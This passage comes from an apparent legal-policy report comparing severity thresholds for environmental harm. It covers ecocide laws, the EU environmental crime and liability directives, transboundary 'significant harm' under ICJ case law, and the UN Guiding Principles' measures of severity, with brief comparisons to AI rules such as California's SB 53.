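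Belgium kept the definitions of the three adjectives almost unchanged. *Le crime d'écocide* (Simons, 2024), a presentation from the Belgian justice ministry, quotes them in full. "Long-term" still means irreversible or beyond natural recovery within a reasonable time. "Widespread" keeps the same alternative criteria, and the Belgian version adds damage that crosses a regional border, so pollution drifting from Flanders into Wallonia would qualify.

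These broad definitions make each criterion easy to meet, so the change from a mixed test to a cumulative one is much less restrictive. In Belgium, a severe spill could count as both widespread and long-term if the damage crossed a regional border and healed slowly. Additional Protocol I also requires all of its criteria to be met, but its "widespread" and "long-term" are usually read as much more demanding.

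### The EU directive and the European convention

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1203* (2024) instead requires member states to punish a list of specific offences, such as illegal discharges, waste dumping and unauthorised building projects, and to treat the worst cases as "qualified" offences with heavier penalties. *A Critical Evaluation of the New EU Environmental Crime Directive 2024/1203* credits this second tier largely to the European Parliament. One of the directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) states that qualified offences can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'", but the binding articles do not use the word.

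An offence becomes qualified if it causes widespread and substantial damage that is "either irreversible or long-lasting" to the quality of air, soil or water, to a protected habitat, or to an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value. International Law Blog's *Articulating ecocide and qualified environmental offences under the environmental crime directive* (2024) reads these criteria as cumulative. However, destroying such a habitat or ecosystem outright is enough by itself. For example, destroying a small but valuable marsh would qualify without separate proof that the damage was widespread or long-lasting.

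For many of the ordinary offences, the directive also has a factor list for deciding whether damage is "substantial". Courts must consider one or more of these, where relevant:

- the baseline condition of the environment, meaning its state before the damage;
- whether the damage is long-lasting, medium-term or short-term;
- its extent;
- whether it is reversible.

There are no figures or weights, so two judges could reach different results about the same polluted river, but each would have to base the decision on matters that experts can investigate. The baseline matters most where a place was already in poor condition, because a discharge that kills the last fish in a dirty canal may do less damage than the same discharge into a clean lake.

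The list overlaps with the test for qualified offences. A judge may rely on duration and extent to find damage substantial, and must then ask separately whether it is widespread and long-lasting. In the second test, "substantial" may have been meant to measure severity, but the directive does not define it differently there.

The European Union's directive deals with lawful projects by requiring every offence to breach environmental law. A permit is no defence if the company got it by fraud, corruption or coercion, or if the permit plainly violates the relevant legal requirements. This test is more precise than the panel's "unlawful", and courts don't have to weigh a dam's electricity against the forest it floods. It also excludes destruction that the law properly permits. Bertram still finds the directive much more ambitious than Belgium's law, partly because many of the directive's ordinary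 offences also cover serious negligence.

Its penalties are still higher for causing death than for damaging nature. A qualified offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least eight years, even if it hurts nobody. For several ordinary offences, the maximum must be at least ten years if the offence causes even one death.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with a wider membership, followed the EU's structure. Its *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* opened for signature on December 3, 2025. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the convention creates a "particularly serious offence" for intentional acts that cause irreversible, extensive and substantial damage to an ecosystem, a protected habitat, or air, soil or water. Unlawful again means breaking a domestic environmental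 rule or decision, and a corruptly obtained permit does not make the act lawful.

### One phrase, several tests

The proposal closest to the panel's wording is before the ICC's member states. Vanuatu submitted it with Fiji and Samoa in September 2024, and it is based on the panel's definition, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Model Law*. Adding a crime requires a two-thirds majority and then ratification by individual states. Heller pointed out in 2021 that an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so those most likely to allow ecocide could stay out.

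Senator Raffy Tulfo introduced an ecocide bill in the Philippines in October 2026. According to Stop Ecocide International's *Philippines*, the bill keeps the panel's "unlawful or wanton" wording and likelihood standard but refers to "severe, widespread or long-term" damage. Read literally, this small change adopts ENMOD's disjunctive test, which would cover mild damage over a large area. The panel deliberately excluded such damage. The drafters may have meant only to shorten the phrase.

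| Text | Damage | Lawful but wanton acts | Must the damage happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, 2021 | severe, and widespread or long-term | covered | no |
| Belgium, Article 94 | severe, widespread and long-term | not covered | yes |
| EU directive, qualified offence | widespread, substantial, and irreversible or long-lasting; or destruction of an ecosystem or protected habitat | not covered | yes |
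| Council of Europe, particularly serious offence | irreversible, extensive and substantial | not covered | yes |
| Philippine Senate bill | severe, widespread or long-term | covered | no |

Heller and the ICC Forum comment wanted to remove "wanton" so that an act could be ecocide whatever its benefits. The three European texts dropped the word for nearly the opposite reason. European lawmakers kept "unlawful" as a requirement, so an act that breaks no relevant law cannot be ecocide, however little it achieves. This made the law more certain, but left it unable to punish terrible projects that a government had validly approved.

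### What is in force in December 2026

Belgium's ecocide law has been in force since September 1, 2026, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Belgium's ecocide law enters into force*. People face more than 15 and up to 20 years in prison, and companies face fines of €1.2 million to €1.6 million. The law does not apply to earlier acts, so the lack of a known conviction in its first three months is almost no evidence of whether it works.

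The EU directive took effect in May 2024 and required member states to pass national laws implementing it by May 21, 2026. Germany's government produced its draft law only that month, and in July two opposition parties were still asking for a separate crime of ecocide. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* also reports that Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and that Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament in September. *Globally-binding tool to fight environmental crimes adopted by Council of Europe* (Rinaldi, 2025) explains that the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after ten ratifications, eight of them by the Council's member states.

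Other proposals are at earlier stages. Committees of Argentina's Senate approved an ecocide bill in June 2026. Jojo Mehta, co-founder of Stop Ecocide International, had earlier listed Scotland, Brazil, the Netherlands, Italy and Peru among the places with proposals under way. In *Making the Necessary Possible*, Lledó (2026), who sat on the 2021 panel, presents a model law that a group of Latin American lawyers drafted for the region's civil-law systems.

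The Environmental Law Institute counts fourteen states with a crime of ecocide. Many of these laws are much older than the panel's text, including those of Vietnam, Russia, Ukraine and several other former Soviet republics. They typically punish mass destruction of plants or animals, or pollution, that causes or could cause an "ecological catastrophe". France's 2021 law also uses the word "ecocide", but Bertram describes it as a new label for existing environmental offences committed intentionally.

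The ICC Forum comment found no reported conviction under any national ecocide law and suggests that vague wording may be one reason. That is plausible, but convictions would also be absent, however precise the wording, if governments treated these laws as symbolic. Ukraine is the main country to have used its ecocide law, and its charges against two Russian generals over the Oskil dam may give a court its first chance to decide what counts as an ecological catastrophe.

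## The EU Environmental Liability Directive: damage measured against a baseline

The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, requires businesses to prevent or repair the damage they do to nature. A public authority applies it without a criminal trial, and it does not compensate victims. Its severity threshold is "significant" damage. For wildlife, the authority compares the damaged population or habitat with its baseline condition, the state it would be in without the damage. The size of the difference also determines how much repair the business must do.

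EU countries reported up to 1,989 cases between 2007 and 2021, so authorities have used this threshold far more than the ones for environmental damage in war. But about two-thirds of the cases came from Hungary and Poland. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (July 2026) found that many countries treat "significant" as a very high threshold, and that authorities often use other laws instead.

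### Who decides and who pays

The Directive covers damage to protected species and habitats, to water and to land. Annex III lists activities that it treats as hazardous, such as waste management and the manufacture of dangerous chemicals. Businesses that carry out these activities are liable for all three kinds of damage even if they did nothing wrong. Other businesses are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault or negligent.

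A business whose activity creates an imminent threat of damage must act without delay to prevent it. If damage occurs, the business must contain it, tell the authority and propose repairs. The authority decides who caused the damage, whether it is significant and which repairs to require. If the business does nothing, the authority can do the work itself and recover the cost. Affected people and environmental groups can ask the authority to act, and can go to court if it refuses.

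Diffuse pollution falls outside the Directive unless someone can link it to particular businesses. If fertiliser from a thousand farms ruins a lake and nobody can trace the damage to any of them, no farm has to repair it, however bad the damage becomes. The Directive also excludes damage from war, nuclear accidents and incidents covered by certain marine treaties.

Member states may excuse a business that was not at fault from paying for repairs if a permit expressly allowed the emission, or if scientists at the time did not consider it likely to cause damage. About half of them allow each defence. In its 2017 *Folk* ruling, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a country could not exclude damage from the directive merely because national law had authorised the activity. A man with fishing rights on an Austrian river had complained that a hydroelectric plant kept changing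 the water level and killing fish. The court also held that people with fishing rights could ask the authority to act and challenge its decision.

### From a baseline to a finding of "significant"

The Directive defines the baseline as the condition that would have existed without the damage, "estimated on the basis of the best information available". This may differ from the last measurement before the accident. The authority must then find a "measurable adverse change" from the baseline.

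For protected species and habitats, Annex I contains a factor list for deciding whether the change is significant. The authority should use measurable data such as:

- the number of individuals, their density or the area they cover;
- the role of those individuals or that area in conserving the species or habitat, and its rarity;
- the species' capacity to reproduce, or the habitat's capacity to regenerate;
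- the capacity to recover within a short time with no help beyond stronger protection.

The list of factors in Annex I, like the one in the EU's 2024 directive on environmental crime, has no figures or weights. But under Annex I, an authority need not classify some changes as significant, including changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations and damage from which the species or habitat will recover quickly without intervention.

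In a hypothetical case, a chemical spill reaches a river that is home to a protected fish species. Surveys over the previous ten years found an average of 1,000 fish, and every yearly count was within 10% of that average. A week after the spill, surveyors count 570.

The summer was dry, and the population in a similar stretch that the spill did not reach fell by 5%. The best estimate of the baseline is therefore 950 fish rather than the original 1,000. Since 570 remain, the spill reduced the population by 380 fish, or 40% of the baseline.

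Normal variation could explain a count as low as about 855, 10% below the baseline, but not one of 570. Biologists expect the population to regain 76 fish a year, so natural recovery would take five years. The Directive doesn't define "a short time", but five years is hard to call short because it exceeds the fish's four-year lifespan. If the river also holds one of only three populations in the region, the authority would very probably find the damage significant.

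A count of 900 would have been within the normal range, so the authority could have treated the loss as insignificant. It could also have done so if 380 fish had died but others were certain to swim in and replace them by the next spring.

Under Annex I, damage with a proven effect on human health must be classified as significant, regardless of the other criteria. If the spill killed only 50 fish but several people became ill from eating the survivors, the authority would still have to treat the damage as significant. The rule sets no minimum number of people or degree of illness, though the word "proven" could exclude many cases in which doctors only suspect a link.

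The tests for water and land are less detailed. Water damage must significantly harm the ecological, chemical or quantitative status of the water, but the Directive lists no criteria for judging significance. Land damage is contamination that creates a significant risk to human health, so soil poisonous only to plants and animals does not count. The baseline method therefore matters mainly for wildlife and water.

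### Long-standing practices and the black tern

Authorities also do not have to count changes that result from the "normal management" of a site, including management "as carried on previously by owners or operators". Read broadly, this would excuse almost any harmful practice that had gone on long enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reading in 2020 in *Naturschutzbund*, a case about the Eiderstedt peninsula in northern Germany. An environmental group argued that draining farmland there had harmed the black tern, a protected water bird. The court held that management of a protected site is normal only if it complies with the EU's laws on birds and habitats. The court's press release, *Legal persons governed by public law may be liable for environmental damage* (2020), adds that a public body can be liable even when it is performing a task the law has given it,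 such as operating a pumping station.

The European Commission reports that the case began more than 15 years ago and, despite the ruling, has still not led to any repair. In that time the terns have declined from 28 breeding pairs to 15.

### How the baseline sets the repair

For water, species and habitats, a business may owe up to three kinds of repair:

- **Primary remediation** returns the damaged site to its baseline, or towards it.
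- **Complementary remediation** makes up for anything that primary remediation cannot restore, at another site if necessary.
- **Compensatory remediation** makes up for what nature and the public lose while they wait for recovery.

In the river example, suppose the company cleans the riverbed and restocks the fish. The population rises steadily from 570 to 900 over two years and then stops growing. It is still 50 below the baseline, so the company must also improve another stretch of river enough to support 50 more fish.

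If that second project also takes effect after two years, the shortfall will have shrunk from 380 to 50 by then. An average of 215 fish will have been missing for two years, a loss of 430 "fish-years". The company could make up for this loss by creating habitat that supports 43 extra fish for ten years. It would probably have to provide somewhat more than that, because Annex II requires an allowance for the delay before the benefits arrive.

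Under ENMOD and Additional Protocol I, damage must last a minimum time to count. Under the Directive, each extra year without recovery increases the repair required, so nobody has to choose between a minimum of a season and one of thirty years. The authority must still decide what "a short time" means before it can find the damage significant.

An Italian case shows how the three kinds of repair can work when a site cannot be fully cleaned. An industrial site had discharged solvents that spread through almost 14 square kilometres of groundwater. Cleaning the deepest water was considered impossible, so the authorities required measures to clean polluted water elsewhere in the region and to protect other groundwater that people could use in the meantime. The work is still under way.

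These extra duties can be very expensive. In 2010 a French government paper estimated that repairing the damage from a fire that had released pesticides would have cost €4 million under the law implementing the Directive, compared with just over €10,000 under other national law. Given such sums, companies unsurprisingly argue that the Directive does not apply to them.

In practice, operators seldom pay the full cost of remediation. The Commission found that authorities only very rarely require complementary or compensatory remediation, even when they apply the Directive. It suggests cost and the authorities' lack of expertise as likely reasons. Some companies also go bankrupt before they can pay. After the operator of a Finnish nickel and zinc mine became insolvent, the government spent €100 million to protect nearby lakes.

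### Who reports cases

The Commission's figures come from the member states. They include imminent threats as well as actual damage, although some countries did not record threats.

| Member state | April 2007 to April 2013 | May 2013 to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 563 | 15 |
| Poland | 506 | 236 |
| Italy | up to 150 | 7 |
| Germany | 60 | 12 |
| Greece | 51 | 165 |
| Latvia | 16 | 43 |
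| Spain | 12 | 49 |
| Portugal | 8 | 25 |
| The other 19 | 24 | 47 |
| **Total** | **up to 1,390** | **599** |

In the first of these periods, which the Commission's 2016 review covered, Hungary and Poland reported about 87% of the cases of actual damage. The review attributed such differences largely to the lack of a common understanding of "significant". Czechia, Ireland, Croatia, Malta and the Netherlands have never reported a case.

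The case counts reflect administrative practice more than the state of the environment. Hungary's count fell from 563 to 15 partly because officials began checking whether each case met the Directive's criteria, and only 14 of the 189 they screened did. For the second period, Hungary and Germany also supplied figures only from June 2019. Latvia's total includes 26 cases caused by one man, who deliberately polluted roadsides in 26 places with a substance containing cyanide. Another country might have counted these as a single case.

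The Commission found no evidence that the Directive is working by making businesses more careful, which is how some people explain the low number of reported cases. It points out that countries record far more environmental damage than they report under the Directive. Danish municipalities, for instance, recorded 3,114 incidents in about three years, while Denmark has reported one case since 2008.

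That comparison doesn't prove that authorities are evading the Directive, since most of those incidents may have been minor. Finland's environment institute studied 627 incidents in detail and thought only three could plausibly qualify, which suggests that the threshold itself excludes most damage, at least as Finland reads it. Germany is better evidence of avoidance, because it identified 147 cases in the second period but handled 135 of them under other laws.

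Officials have reason to prefer those other laws because many set numerical limits for pollutants in soil or water, which an inspector can check quickly. Under the Directive, the authority must first investigate whether the damage is significant, and by then another agency has often opened a case under a different law. Greece has no separate liability law of this kind, which helps explain why it reports so many cases.

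### One word, many readings

National authorities have interpreted the threshold in ways that have little support in the text. The Commission confirmed that Denmark, France and Slovenia had required damage to wildlife to be "severe" or "almost catastrophic". Polish authorities and courts have required it to affect a species across the whole country, the whole EU or its entire natural range. Under the Polish interpretation, the loss of 40% of the fish in one river would almost never count.

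Several countries, including Spain and Ireland, recognised water damage only if it affected an entire "water body", the unit that EU water law uses for monitoring. The average river water body is 1 kilometre long in Denmark and 37 kilometres in Bulgaria. A spill that ruined 5 kilometres of river could therefore cover five average Danish water bodies but only about a seventh of a Bulgarian one. Denmark added a rule that water damage must last at least a year.

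Splitting an event between the Directive and other national law can reduce the repair owed, because only the Directive requires complementary and compensatory work. After a fertiliser spill in Denmark, for example, the authority applied the Directive to the polluted river but other national law to the soil and riverbanks.

In 2019 the EU amended the Directive to require guidelines on the meaning of "environmental damage". The European Commission issued them in 2021 in response to the "lack of uniform application" that its 2016 review had found. Under the guidelines, local damage to wildlife can count as environmental damage, and so can damage to a small part of a water body, even if the water body's official classification doesn't fall. But the guidelines contain no numerical thresholds, because adding those would have required new legislation. IMPEL's *EU COM Notice*, from a network of European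 environmental enforcement agencies, notes that they also give no technical guidance on how to assess a case.

The guidelines bind only the Commission. Courts in Finland and Sweden have used them, while authorities in Spain and Poland have kept their narrower readings. In 2021 the European Parliament asked for a regulation, which would apply directly and leave countries less room to differ. The 2026 evaluation still describes the "significant" threshold as imprecise, but it does not recommend legislative changes because that was not its purpose.

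Better guidance would probably help, but money and training also seem to matter. Spain, Portugal and Greece invested heavily in training and methods, and all three reported more cases in the second period, while the EU total fell by more than half.

### When nobody measured the baseline

Fish are easier to count than social harms such as a loss of public trust, but there is often no count from before an accident. The Directive therefore requires only the best available information about earlier conditions. The IMPEL guide to assessing damage lets investigators use modelling and expert judgement as well as measurements from before and after the event. In a case about a polluted river, Finland's Supreme Administrative Court observed that even routine official water sampling does not include every aquatic species.

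A rough baseline may be enough to decide whether damage is significant. In the river example, suppose no one had surveyed the fish before the spill, and experts could estimate only that there would have been between 700 and 1,200 without it. A count of 570 would then mean a loss of between 19% and 53%, and even the lower figure exceeds a normal variation of 10%. But the company might have to replace anywhere from 130 to 630 fish, so its repair bill could vary almost fivefold. For a smaller spill, the same uncertainty could make it unclear whether the company owed anything.

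Normal variation is hard to estimate without several years of data. A single survey before the spill might give a fair baseline, but it could not show whether a 20% drop was unusual. A company could then reasonably argue that the population often fell by that much.

The Directive can cover damage from an activity that began before April 30, 2007 and continued afterwards, but it doesn't specify the date for measuring the baseline. If a factory has leaked into a river since 1990 and an authority uses the river's condition in 2007 as the baseline, it would treat 17 years of damage as normal, and the company would owe less as a result.

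## Harm across borders: the "significant harm" threshold

International law requires every state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. This duty is customary law, so it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. The threshold for significant harm is low, since the harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The duty also covers the risk of harm, so a state can breach it before any harm occurs.

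Crossing the threshold obliges a government to assess the danger, warn and consult its neighbours, and take reasonable precautions, but it does not make the activity illegal. In two river disputes, decided in 2010 and 2015, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for cases between states, found that governments had skipped some of these steps. It rejected claims that they had also breached their substantive duties to protect the environment. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the ICJ found that the duty to prevent significant harm also covers climate change, to which every country contributes.

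### From one smelter to a general duty

Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted across the border and caused damage in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000 for the damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law.

In 1941, the tribunal ruled on future damage, holding that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Later law clearly lowered the required severity of harm, but did not obviously lower the standard of proof.

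The ICJ broadened the rule. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case between Britain and Albania, it held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1996 it added that states must respect the environment in areas beyond any country's control, such as the high seas.

The International Law Commission worked out the details between 1997 and 2001 in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a set of 19 articles. The Commission recommended turning them into a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*. The General Assembly only took note of them, as the Commission's former special rapporteur recalls (Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The Commission's official page,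 *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them. The articles are therefore not binding in themselves, but the ICJ cites the commentary when it explains the customary duty.

### What counts as significant

The Commission placed "significant" above "detectable" but below "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something such as health, industry, property, farming or the environment. Metal from a factory is not significant harm if only a laboratory could detect it in a neighbouring country's river. If the pollution stops farmers from using the water for a few weeks every summer, the harm is probably significant, though not catastrophic.

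The Commission saw the significance of harm as mainly a question of fact, but admitted that it also involves a value judgement, which can change as people learn more about a resource or come to care about it. Two governments might agree that a dam has cut the fish catch by 8% but disagree about whether that loss is significant.

The adjective alone is a poor guide to how serious the harm must be. Experts advising the Brundtland Commission, a UN inquiry into environment and development, used "substantial" for harm that was "not minor or insignificant", which is close to what the International Law Commission meant by "significant". But some national authorities applying the EU's Environmental Liability Directive have read "significant" to mean almost catastrophic.

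The articles cover only harm that results from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission excluded harm from monetary, social and economic policies to keep the subject manageable. If a central bank raises interest rates and ruins exporters in a neighbouring country, the articles do not apply, however large the loss. This limit is an obstacle to applying the rule to AI, since many of the harms at issue are not physical.

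Some people wanted an annex listing dangerous activities. The Commission decided against it because new technology would soon make the list out of date, and because the risk depends mostly on how and where someone carries out an activity. California's legislature instead included a closed list in SB 53 of the ways a model can cause a catastrophe.

### Joining severity to probability

Article 2 defines the risk of significant harm so that it includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Probability and magnitude set the threshold together. One simple way to picture this is to multiply the chance of an accident by the damage it would do, as in this invented example:

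| Activity | Yearly chance of an accident | Damage | Chance × damage | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky chemical plant | 1 in 2 | $10 million | $5 million | yes |
| Large dam | 1 in 10,000 | $50 billion | $5 million | yes |
| Small fuel depot | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 | no |

The depot is not covered because the Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. The articles contain no formula and no figures for "high", "low" or "disastrous". But the Commission described a spectrum of risks, so a 1 in 100 chance of $500 million in damage, which also has an expected damage of $5 million, would presumably count. The estimate for the dam is the least reliable of the three, because few dams of that kind have failed and a 1 in 10,000 chance is hard to check.

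The Commission's definition can include very unlikely dangers if the harm would be bad enough. Additional Protocol I leaves them out, since an army would not normally "expect" damage with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

Whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer would have seen. A government can't escape the duty by failing to look for risks, but it isn't at fault for an accident that nobody could have foreseen. The assessment can also change while the activity stays the same. An earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, or scientists may discover a weakness in the material of an old dam, and the duties would begin at that point.

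### The steps a government must take

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant on a river, five kilometres upstream of a border. Under the articles, its government must:

1. find out whether the plant could cause significant harm across the border, using warning signs such as its location and the substances it will handle;
2. forbid the company to start without an authorisation, and require another for any major change;
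3. base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to people, property and the environment in the other country;
4. if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, notify the neighbour, send it the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding;
5. consult the neighbour in good faith about precautions, if either side asks;
6. exchange information with the neighbour for as long as the plant operates.

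During consultations, the two governments seek a fair balance of interests by considering factors such as the degree of risk, the benefits of the plant, the cost of prevention, the possibility of building elsewhere, and the standards that the neighbour applies to its own factories. The International Law Commission did not rank or weight these factors. If the talks fail, the host government can still approve the plant, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account.

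The government that wants the plant is also the first to judge whether it is risky, so it may be tempted to find no risk. Article 11 offers some protection. A neighbour that has received no warning can ask for one if it has reasonable grounds for concern and documents them. If the two governments still disagree, they must consult, and in the meantime the neighbour can ask for precautions or, where appropriate, a temporary halt.

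The standard throughout is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care to find, prevent and reduce harm. (Companies have a separate responsibility, also called due diligence, under human rights standards.) A state doesn't have to guarantee that no harm will occur, but the care it must take grows with the danger, so a nuclear plant calls for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than a paper mill. The Commission also expected more of rich countries than of poor ones, without excusing poor ones altogether.

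A government can't meet the standard of due diligence merely by following its usual practice. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned a Confederate warship built in Britain, the British government argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic affairs. The tribunal preferred the American view that diligence should be proportional to what is at stake, and thought that a state with inadequate laws had to change them. After pollution from the Sandoz company reached the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

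### What the river cases turned on

In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina. According to Payne (2010) in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, Argentina objected strongly. It sued in May 2006, and the mill began operating in November 2007.

In April 2010, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* that Uruguay had breached its obligations to cooperate with Argentina and with the two countries' joint river commission while planning the mill. But the court found that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations to protect the environment by authorising the mill's construction and operation.

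The judges rejected the claim about lack of care because they found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had not acted with due diligence (Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Lack of care is hard for a complaining state to prove, because the other government holds much of the evidence about how it supervises a factory. Cariboni thought the case mainly showed how weak the river's pollution rules were. Weak rules make lack of care even harder to prove, since a mill can pollute a good deal without breaking them.

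*The case concerning the pulp mills on the river Uruguay* (2025) criticises the ICJ for deciding every disputed point in the way most favourable to the state promoting the project. This is an overstatement, since Uruguay lost on procedure. But by the time the court ruled, the mill had been running for more than two years, so consultation could no longer affect the decision to build it.

The case mattered more for later projects because the ICJ held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The court let each state decide what the assessment should contain, so an assessment could still be poor.

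Costa Rica and Nicaragua later sued each other over work on and beside the San Juan River. In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice rejected Costa Rica's environmental complaints about Nicaragua's dredging. It ruled for Nicaragua on one point, finding that Costa Rica had failed to assess the environmental impact of a road.

| Activity | Procedural duties | Substantive environmental duties |
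|---|---|---|
| Uruguay's pulp mill | breached | not breached |
| Nicaragua's dredging | not breached | not breached |
| Costa Rica's road | breached | not breached |

The road case shows why a claim that a state failed to assess a risk can succeed when a claim of damage fails. Nicaragua only had to show that the road carried a risk of significant harm and that Costa Rica had not assessed it properly. Plans, maps and knowledge of the terrain can establish a risk. The ICJ also held that the risk depends on the surroundings, so the same road might need an assessment beside a fragile wetland but not in a desert.

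In 2018 the court did order Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for environmental damage. But Nicaragua was liable for violating Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty, and in its 2015 judgment the court had found no breach of the duty to prevent harm. As with Iraq's liability for the Gulf War, the conduct was already unlawful, so the damage did not have to reach a high threshold.

In 2018 the ICJ held that a state can recover compensation for damage to the environment "in and of itself". This compensation can cover the state's own expenses and the loss of what nature provides until the environment recovers. The claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the unlawful act and the damage. A claim can still succeed when the exact amount is uncertain, because the judges may decide on a fair sum.

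In 2022, the ICJ ruled on a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over the waters of the Silala. It confirmed that the duty to prevent harm begins only where there is a risk of significant harm. It also stressed that countries sharing a river need to cooperate closely and continuously to protect it.

### Climate change and harms that add up

In 2023, the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court rejected some governments' argument that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct damage across a border, such as fumes from a smelter, and not a worldwide process with countless sources. It found that greenhouse gases are already causing significant harm, including rising seas, damaged ecosystems and extreme weather, based on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. It did not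 set a minimum temperature or area for significant harm.

The opinion's most useful addition is that the activities of several countries can together create a risk of significant harm, even if it is hard to work out each country's share of the responsibility. Suppose 50 countries pollute a shared sea, and each adds 2% of the concentration that would kill its fish. No country's pollution would kill the fish by itself, but the total would. Under the opinion, every government must consider how its own activities add to those of others, and must cooperate to reduce the total.

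The EU's Environmental Liability Directive mostly excludes such diffuse pollution. The difference makes sense because the Directive sets out who must repair the damage, while the ICJ was asking whether governments had taken enough care. The wrongful act is that failure of care rather than the emission itself, so a government may commit it by leaving private polluters unregulated, licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels.

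The United Nations text of the opinion describes the standard of care for the climate as "stringent", because the science is clear and the danger is universal and urgent. States must have effective laws and enforce them. They must look for relevant scientific information, use readily available technologies, and assess projects that would contribute especially large emissions. They may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay. Richer countries must do more, and the standard rises as a country develops.

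A state that fails to take the measures within its power has broken the law even if nobody can prove that its failure caused any damage. To win compensation, a claimant must also link its loss to climate change, which scientists can often do for heatwaves, floods and droughts, and then to a particular state's breach. The ICJ rejected both the argument that this second link is impossible to prove and the argument that courts should presume it. It noted that scientists can calculate each country's share of emissions. However, a country with 2% of emissions would not automatically owe 2% of the damage, since emitting is not unlawful in itself.

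All states have an interest in protecting the climate, so any state can complain about a breach. A state that has suffered no injury can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it can't claim compensation for itself.

The opinion is not binding. On May 20, 2026, the General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The opponents included the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026), an Italian magazine article, describes an American campaign to make Vanuatu withdraw the resolution, and predicts that the vote will have no immediate practical effect.

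Some courts have already cited the opinion. Internazionale gives the example of a ruling that the Dutch government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. That case concerned a government's treatment of its own residents, so it did not test the duty states owe each other. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the General Assembly's resolution will become a reference point in future climate cases.

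### Does a low threshold invite disputes?

"Significant" has no numerical definition and depends partly on values, so two governments can disagree about it in good faith. A hostile government could also use the term to obstruct a neighbour's projects. Such disputes can take years to resolve. Argentina waited almost four years for its judgment, and Costa Rica waited five years for its main judgment and over two more for the one on compensation.

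A low threshold is sensible because crossing it leads to care and consultation, not a ban. A government that wrongly treats a harmless factory as risky pays for a study and loses perhaps six months, but if it wrongly treats a dangerous factory as harmless, its neighbour may lose a river. The articles also limit obstruction, since a complaining state must document its concerns and has no veto.

Some delegates at the General Assembly worried that balancing the two states' interests might weaken the duty of care. According to the International Law Commission, the special rapporteur answered that the balance only defines the duty in a way both sides can accept. That works when the states reach an agreement, but otherwise the state with the project decides, and its neighbour may have to go to court to prove a lack of care.

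A state's obligations also go beyond consultation. If it fails to exercise due diligence, it breaches international law and may have to repeal the measures that caused the breach and, if it caused damage, pay compensation. Governments therefore have good reason to argue about whether a risk is significant. So far, though, proof seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the vagueness of "significant". Argentina could show that Uruguay had not cooperated properly, but not that it had regulated the mill carelessly. A low threshold is most useful for the procedural duties, because judges can establish that a government skipped an assessment without measuring the effect on the river.

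## Business and human rights: scale, scope and irremediability

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how governments and companies should prevent and repair harm to people. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject, developed them, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. A harm that kills nobody can rank high on all three of the principles' measures of severity, which are scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their earlier situation).

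The criteria mainly help a company decide which harms to deal with first. Unlike the casualty figure in California's SB 53, they don't set a minimum level of harm. The Guiding Principles are not binding, but the European Union wrote the criteria into a directive in 2024. After two rounds of amendments, the directive will apply only to very large companies, starting in July 2029. Some methods for assessing AI systems also use the criteria.

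### What the criteria measure

The commentary to Principle 14 defines severity: "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character." The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide prepared with Ruggie, states that an impact needs only one of these characteristics to be severe, although the "and" suggests that it needs all three. In practice they often occur together, because a harm that is graver or affects more people is usually harder to undo.

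The word "scale" is easy to misread, because in the law on crimes against humanity it usually refers to the size of an attack.

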